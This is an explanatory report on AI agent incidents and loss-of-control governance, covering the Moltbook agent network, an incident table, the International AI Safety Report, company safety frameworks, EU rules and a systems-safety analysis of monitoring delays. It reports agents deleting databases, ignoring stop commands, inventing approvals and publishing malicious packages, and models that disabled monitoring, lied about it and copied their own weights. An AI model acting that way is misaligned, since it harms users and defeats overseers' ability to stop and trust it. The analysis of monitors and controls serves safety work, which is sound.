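OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and uses whichever language model the owner chooses. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under an earlier name. On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where only such agents were supposed to post. Within three days, its claimed membership had reached 1.5 million agents. Security researchers at the company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled them all, an average of 88 each, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026).

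Thousands of agents on Moltbook appeared to draft manifestos together, debate their own consciousness, found a religion based on crustaceans and declare humanity obsolete. People may have written some of these posts, because the site's database was unsecured and anyone could post under any agent's name. A researcher at MIRI found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

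Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

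An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. Intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours have the same average but a coefficient above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

Li studied two weeks of data on 55,932 agents, of which only 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from suggestions built into the site, and one had mixed origins.

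The method's percentages are rough, because an agent can post irregularly without human influence. A faulty internet connection can cause this, as did the 44 hours in early February when Moltbook was offline. An agent that posted every four hours 20 times, with one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.4 and look human-influenced unless the analyst excluded the gap. The method can also miss human influence, since a person can write a dramatic personality for an agent and then leave it to post on schedule. Li's case against the viral stories is stronger than these figures, because it also rests on the open database and the fabricated screenshots.

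With little direction, the agents on Moltbook did little of interest. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely engaged with those that had engaged with them. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July cooperated extensively, but they were all attempting similar exercises and had something to gain from sharing their work, whereas most agents on Moltbook had no common task.

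*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts telling other agents to do things were common, and that potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing some norm. This is mildly encouraging, though people may have written some of the replies. The study examined agents' posts but not logs of their tool use, so it cannot show whether any agent followed a risky instruction on its owner's computer.

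That gap matters because an agent cannot easily tell a staged call to action from a sincere one, and an agent with access to email or money can do real damage by acting on a joke. The network has also outlasted the initial attention. Meta bought it in March, and it later had more than 200,000 agents with verified human owners, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). So far, though, the best-documented harm from OpenClaw agents has come from single agents with real permissions, such as the one that emptied an inbox, rather than from anything agents planned together on Moltbook.

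### How severe and how persistent the cases were

All the cases where the damage is known are deviations, the lowest of Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control, but some were much harder to interrupt than others.

| Case | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Serious for one firm and its customers | Low: the agent's part lasted nine seconds |
| Cryptocurrency giveaway | About $270,000, or 37 on Stix and colleagues' scale | Low: a single transfer |
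| Amazon outage | Unclear, because few details are public | Low: over in 13 hours |
| Deleted emails | Minor | Higher: the agent ignored several commands to stop |
| Agent that lost its access to the chat service Discord | Minor | Higher: it went on posting there |
| OpenClaw agent that published malicious software packages | No reported victims | Higher: it carried on when told to stop, and its user could not withdraw the packages |

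The cryptocurrency loss would have to be about 5,000 times larger to reach the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. The expensive cases in this small selection ended quickly, so a ranking by cost alone would put the persistent cases, which most resemble loss of control, at the bottom. The evidence for the persistent cases is also weaker because it comes from users' posts, and the post about malicious packages had no transcript.

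### Warning signs or ordinary accidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to near misses in aviation, which airlines record because the same faults can later cause a crash. They argue that the harm has been small mainly because agents still work mostly with code and data, which people can often restore. The harm will be greater if firms give agents that behave the same way access to power grids or payment systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also treats incidents as warnings, on a scale of five levels numbered from 0. Isolated incidents in real use are enough for Level 2, so by this scale the world has already passed Level 1, where the signs appear only in research.

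However, people were deleting the wrong database long before language models existed. In the Fortune article *'Going rogue'*, Ahmed (2026) asks whether it is time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. On this view, PocketOS had a defective tool, a password that gave too much access and backups that were not stored separately. Engineers already know the remedies, and can apply them without a theory of what the agent wanted: limit each program's access to what it needs, require confirmation before a deletion and store backups separately.

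The ordinary explanation seems sufficient for most of the data losses, but it fits some cases less well than others. A conventional program with a bug does not usually carry on after its user tells it to stop, invent an approval, or publish an attack on someone who rejected its work. Engineers can also normally reproduce a bug and fix it, whereas a model that misbehaves once may behave well in the next hundred runs. A failure to obey a stop command is a failure of control even if it is purely accidental.

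Small failures can help predict severe ones if both have the same cause. An agent that deletes a small firm's records through carelessness could delete a hospital's in the same way, so these accidents are some evidence about larger accidents. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that people cannot shut down at all. Such an agent would have to keep running, obtain computing power and avoid detection over a long period, and nothing in the record of ordinary use comes close to this. Agents that ignored commands or revoked access are more relevant, but ignoring a user for a few minutes is far easier than evading a company that is trying to switch off the server.

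The incident scores measure the strength of the evidence, so a well-documented minor lie can score higher than a poorly documented disaster. The steep fall from 516 incidents at score 5 to one at score 8 therefore can't be used to predict how often catastrophes will happen. No severe loss of control has occurred, so there is no data on what precedes one, and nobody can yet estimate directly how minor failures relate to severe ones.

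A weaker test is to check whether models that often ignore minor instructions also cause more serious accidents per million runs, given similar permissions, as they should if small failures share causes with larger ones. AI companies hold the logs this comparison needs for hosted models, including the number of runs, but nobody holds them for open-weight models on private machines. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has already fallen behind what the models can do. Until someone publishes the number of runs, a rising count of incidents could mean that agents are getting worse or only that more people are using them.

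## How expert assessments, company policies and laws treat changes after release

Without run counts, governments and companies have to rely on expert assessment to judge the risk from public models, and on rules about when to re-examine a model. Most of these rules apply to models, so they cover new weights more easily than new uses of existing weights.

### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

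Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026 that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". They were discussing severe loss of control and based this judgement mainly on abilities the systems still lacked.

A severe loss of control would require an AI system to combine three abilities over a long period in the real world: evading oversight, working alone for long periods, and continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues considered this beyond current systems. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it, but models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways, or the researchers caught them. Agents working alone lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles. Models also could not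 reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, which would help them keep running, although in one laboratory study a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server.

Some experts think a future catastrophe is implausible, either because AI systems will never become capable enough or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider it a real possibility. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood uncertain and the potential severity extreme. They found too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control.

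The report appeared about five months before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, and some of its reasons now look weaker. It said that agents could reliably complete coding tasks about half an hour long, and that this length had doubled every seven months on average. At that pace, it would reach about an hour and 40 minutes in a year. AISI has since measured 14 hours on cybersecurity tasks with a large computing budget. The two figures come from different kinds of work, but the later one makes it harder to argue that agents cannot sustain a long effort. The summer incidents also weaken the point about detection, since OpenAI's agents attacked other companies for days before anyone there understood what was happening. The point about persistence remains more convincing, because people could still stop the runs once they noticed.

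The February judgement is therefore poor evidence about the models of December 2026, though nothing since has shown that a public model could permanently escape human control. The UN panel's September brief is more recent, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Bengio and colleagues consider how AI systems are used as well as the models themselves. They ask policymakers to consider whether to set rules on the access and permissions people give AI systems in different settings. They also warn that firms may cut back on such limits when the limits are expensive or slow to develop.

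### When companies reassess a model

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies specified when or how often the company would run evaluations, and seven included plans to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

Anthropic has the clearest timetable. Its policy requires a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not list a better harness as a reason for an extra analysis, so if someone published a much better one the day after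 a Risk Report, Anthropic could wait up to six months to report on its effect.

Regular reports are still a reasonable way to handle gradual improvements, because the company does not have to decide which new technique is important enough to trigger a review. But they help only if the tests keep up with those improvements. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

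OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The framework covers new models, agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. A major new harness from OpenAI could therefore trigger a new assessment, but it is unclear whether a customer's private harness would.

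Some of the thresholds take tools into account. A model can reach the Critical level in biology if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the work without human help. When OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, it described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". But the framework's main categories do not include the abilities most directly relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as areas where the company was still developing threat models and tests.

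OpenAI is replacing parts of this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023 and that models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI still used the existing version to assess Astra two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

Google DeepMind regularly tests its most powerful models and sets an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model can reach a dangerous level of capability between tests. The *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* says that testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding to measure what a finished system might do. The margin between the alert threshold and the dangerous level has to allow for improvements in scaffolding before the next test, which nobody can predict well. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds lower "tracked" capability levels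 to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers this an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

All three companies therefore account for scaffolding to some degree when they test a model. None has clearly promised to retest a public model whenever outsiders find a better way to run it. Such a promise would be hard to keep, because new harnesses appear constantly and most make little difference. A company could instead set a measurable trigger for retesting, such as a public harness that doubles the length of tasks its model can complete.

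### How a rival's release can lower the requirements

Each policy also takes into account that competitors may be less careful. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a comprehensive rewrite published in February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

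Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish its comparison with competitors if it believes the industry is imposing a high level of risk and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection, and to delay its own work until it can.

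*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures likewise depended on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

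The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives these clauses qualified support. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. This reasoning is fair, but it works badly for improvements made after release. Many harnesses work with models from several companies, so a better harness can make all those models more capable at once. Each company could then truthfully say that its competitors' models had become just as dangerous and that its own added little risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models.

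### Two European rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do this. According to METR, the Code calls for signatories to define risk levels based on a model's capabilities, and they may also include its propensities and other measures.

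The Code lets a developer skip some demanding steps, such as evaluation by outside experts, for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. Broadly, a model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, it scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference in its design, abilities or access would increase the risk.

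This is a common way to save effort. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a "relative" assessment, which means inferring a new model's risk from an older model's. The report makes an exception for a model that gains a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer. Such a model may need its own assessment even if it scores lower than the older model on ordinary benchmarks.

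Suppose a company called Northfield assessed a model in 2025, when most agents ran for an hour, and found the risk acceptable. In 2026 it releases a slightly smaller model with slightly lower scores. If better harnesses now let both models work for ten hours, the 2025 judgement is out of date for both. Comparing the two models would show that the new one is no more capable, which would seem to justify lighter duties. The comparison would not reveal the outdated judgement unless Northfield also reassessed the old model.

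A customer who puts the 2025 model in a new harness does not trigger the comparison, because there is no new model to compare. Under the Code, the developer should still update its risk assessment when there is good reason to think it no longer holds, for example because new tools, extra computing or new integrations have materially changed what the model can do. This comes closer to covering new scaffolding than any of Anthropic's listed triggers. However, the duty falls on Northfield, which may not know what its customers have built and cannot know what people do with weights they have downloaded.

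The second rule concerns people who change the weights. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If training Northfield's model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The table applies this threshold to four changes a customer might make.

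| Change | Extra training compute | Share of the original | Does the customer become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harness with access to servers | None | 0% | No |
| Three public models working as a team | None | 0% | No |
| Light fine-tuning that removes refusals | 3 × 10²² | 0.1% | No |
| Heavy retraining | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

Scaffolding and combining models cannot cross this threshold because they involve no training. Most fine-tuning will not cross it either. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning method in Davidson and colleagues' estimates used about 2.5% of the original training compute, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold.

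The threshold is clear, spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they barely altered, and is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for the weights. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, because teaching a model a new language could take far more of it than removing its refusals. European law may regulate what the customer builds in other ways, for instance as a high-risk system. Still, these two rules leave a gap, because the customer who creates a dangerous configuration has no duties as a model provider, and the developer who has those duties may never learn of it.

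In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, users, and companies that host models or build applications on them to secure the systems they each control. OpenAI would benefit from sharing these duties, but customers do control many of the settings that matter. At PocketOS, for example, the cloud provider was better placed than Anthropic to prevent the deletion.

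### Open-weight models as the hardest case

Reassessment after release is much less useful for open-weight models, because a developer that finds a problem cannot withdraw them. Developers therefore have to take most precautions before release, when nobody knows which harnesses people will build.

Monitoring is also difficult. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs the system wants to keep control of it and will make some effort to do so. Someone who downloads a model may be careless or may want it to operate without human control, and need not tell anyone.

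Even so, some researchers who study loss of control have worried less about open-weight models than about those inside leading companies. They reason that the companies' best models are more capable than open ones, so the companies will see dangerous behaviour first and can warn others. Governments or developers could then stop the release of open models with the same abilities. Defenders would also have stronger AI systems than any open model that escaped control.

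The events of summer 2026 give some support to the idea of early warning. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all published what had happened, so people who run open-weight models can learn from their mistakes. But the warning was slow and partly accidental, since OpenAI missed signs for weeks and Anthropic looked only after OpenAI's disclosure. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning, so the same behaviour might lead one company to pause training and another to change a few settings.

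Turning a warning into a worldwide restriction would be even harder. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. A ban in one country would not prevent releases elsewhere, and one developer that kept publishing capable weights would make them available to everyone. Restricting access might not work either. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its Llama model, and the weights were on the open internet about a week later. Enforcing a ban on possession could require governments to search private computers on a scale that few people would accept.

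Better defence is the most convincing reason to worry less, because it does not depend on stopping every release. If well-controlled models run on most of the computing power, they can find and repair weaknesses before weaker open models exploit them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" but says the advantage may be temporary. Defenders have to protect hospitals and small firms that update their software slowly, while an escaped agent needs to find only one that has not updated. Stronger models elsewhere also would not have protected PocketOS, whose agent was already inside the system with a valid password.

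Open weights also have large benefits, including for safety. Outside researchers can study them, test them in any configuration and publish the results without a company's permission. Banning all open weights would end this work, so controlling how people run the largest models might be more practical. Few people own enough computing power to run one at scale, and most others have to rent it. The companies that rent it out could check for agents that keep running after their owners have tried to stop them. These checks would not cover someone with a private data centre, but they could make a large, persistent escape harder.

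### Assessing the whole system

Other industries faced a similar problem long before AI. An aircraft can crash although every part works as its maker intended, because the parts interact badly or an instruction arrives too late. Engineers developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such hazards. It treats safety as a matter of control, and has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
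2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, including the commands that go down and the information that comes back.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it at the wrong moment, or stop it too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and add protections.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company. They built the example from public documents and assumed the company had sensible protections, such as monitoring, restricted access and human review of code. In their diagram, engineers and the agent can both change the company's code, and a safety team oversees them.

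One of the hazards they found is a stop command that works but comes too late. Suppose the monitor detects every dangerous action and raises an alert within 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target for its new monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A staff member then takes ten minutes to decide what to do, and the stop button works at once. If the agent acts every five seconds, it will have taken another 480 actions by then. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in only nine seconds. No component in the hypothetical example has failed, and no test of the model alone would reveal the hazard, because the delay is in the monitoring and the staff's procedures. Requiring approval before any irreversible action fixes the problem without retraining the model.

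Carlucci and colleagues also looked for ways a sound system could gradually become unsafe. When a company installs a more capable model, for example, its monitoring may still be calibrated to the old one. Staff may make one reasonable exception to access rules after another until most of the protection is gone. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of its code first may merely confirm that explanation. Businesses that build agents on public models could have the same problems, and probably have fewer people looking for them.

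The analysis also found gaps in what AI companies publish. Their documents name someone with the authority to expand how widely a model is used, but Carlucci and colleagues found no one named with the authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person internally. Still, if a new harness makes a released model more dangerous, it matters who can restrict the model and how quickly.

### Objections to system-level assessment

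Cost is a problem. Suppose a full analysis takes two engineers two weeks and costs $20,000. A bank could afford that for an agent that moves money, but a firm that pays $200 a month for a coding tool could not. For 100,000 such firms, the total would be $2 billion, and each would have to repeat some of the work when it changed its setup. It would be cheaper if the makers of popular harnesses analysed the standard setup once and customers checked only their own changes. Firms could then reserve full analyses for agents that can affect something critical.

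Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary data is not public. A regulator could use their method to ask a company better questions, but not to judge whether its system was safe enough.

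The methods also have technical limits. The *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers a simple arrangement with one controller. It does not yet fully cover systems of several agents, which are among the hardest to assess by testing models separately. The method that Carlucci and colleagues used to study gradual decline assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it could miss an agent that was trying to evade them. Tests of the model's own capabilities and propensities are still needed to detect such an agent.

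Companies may also resist publishing the information outsiders would need, such as the share of agent activity they monitor, the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to their access rules. Attackers could also use these figures, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details only to an auditor. This could work for a few large AI companies, but no auditor could keep track of everyone who runs a public model, and the owner of a private copy would not have to report anything unless a law required it.
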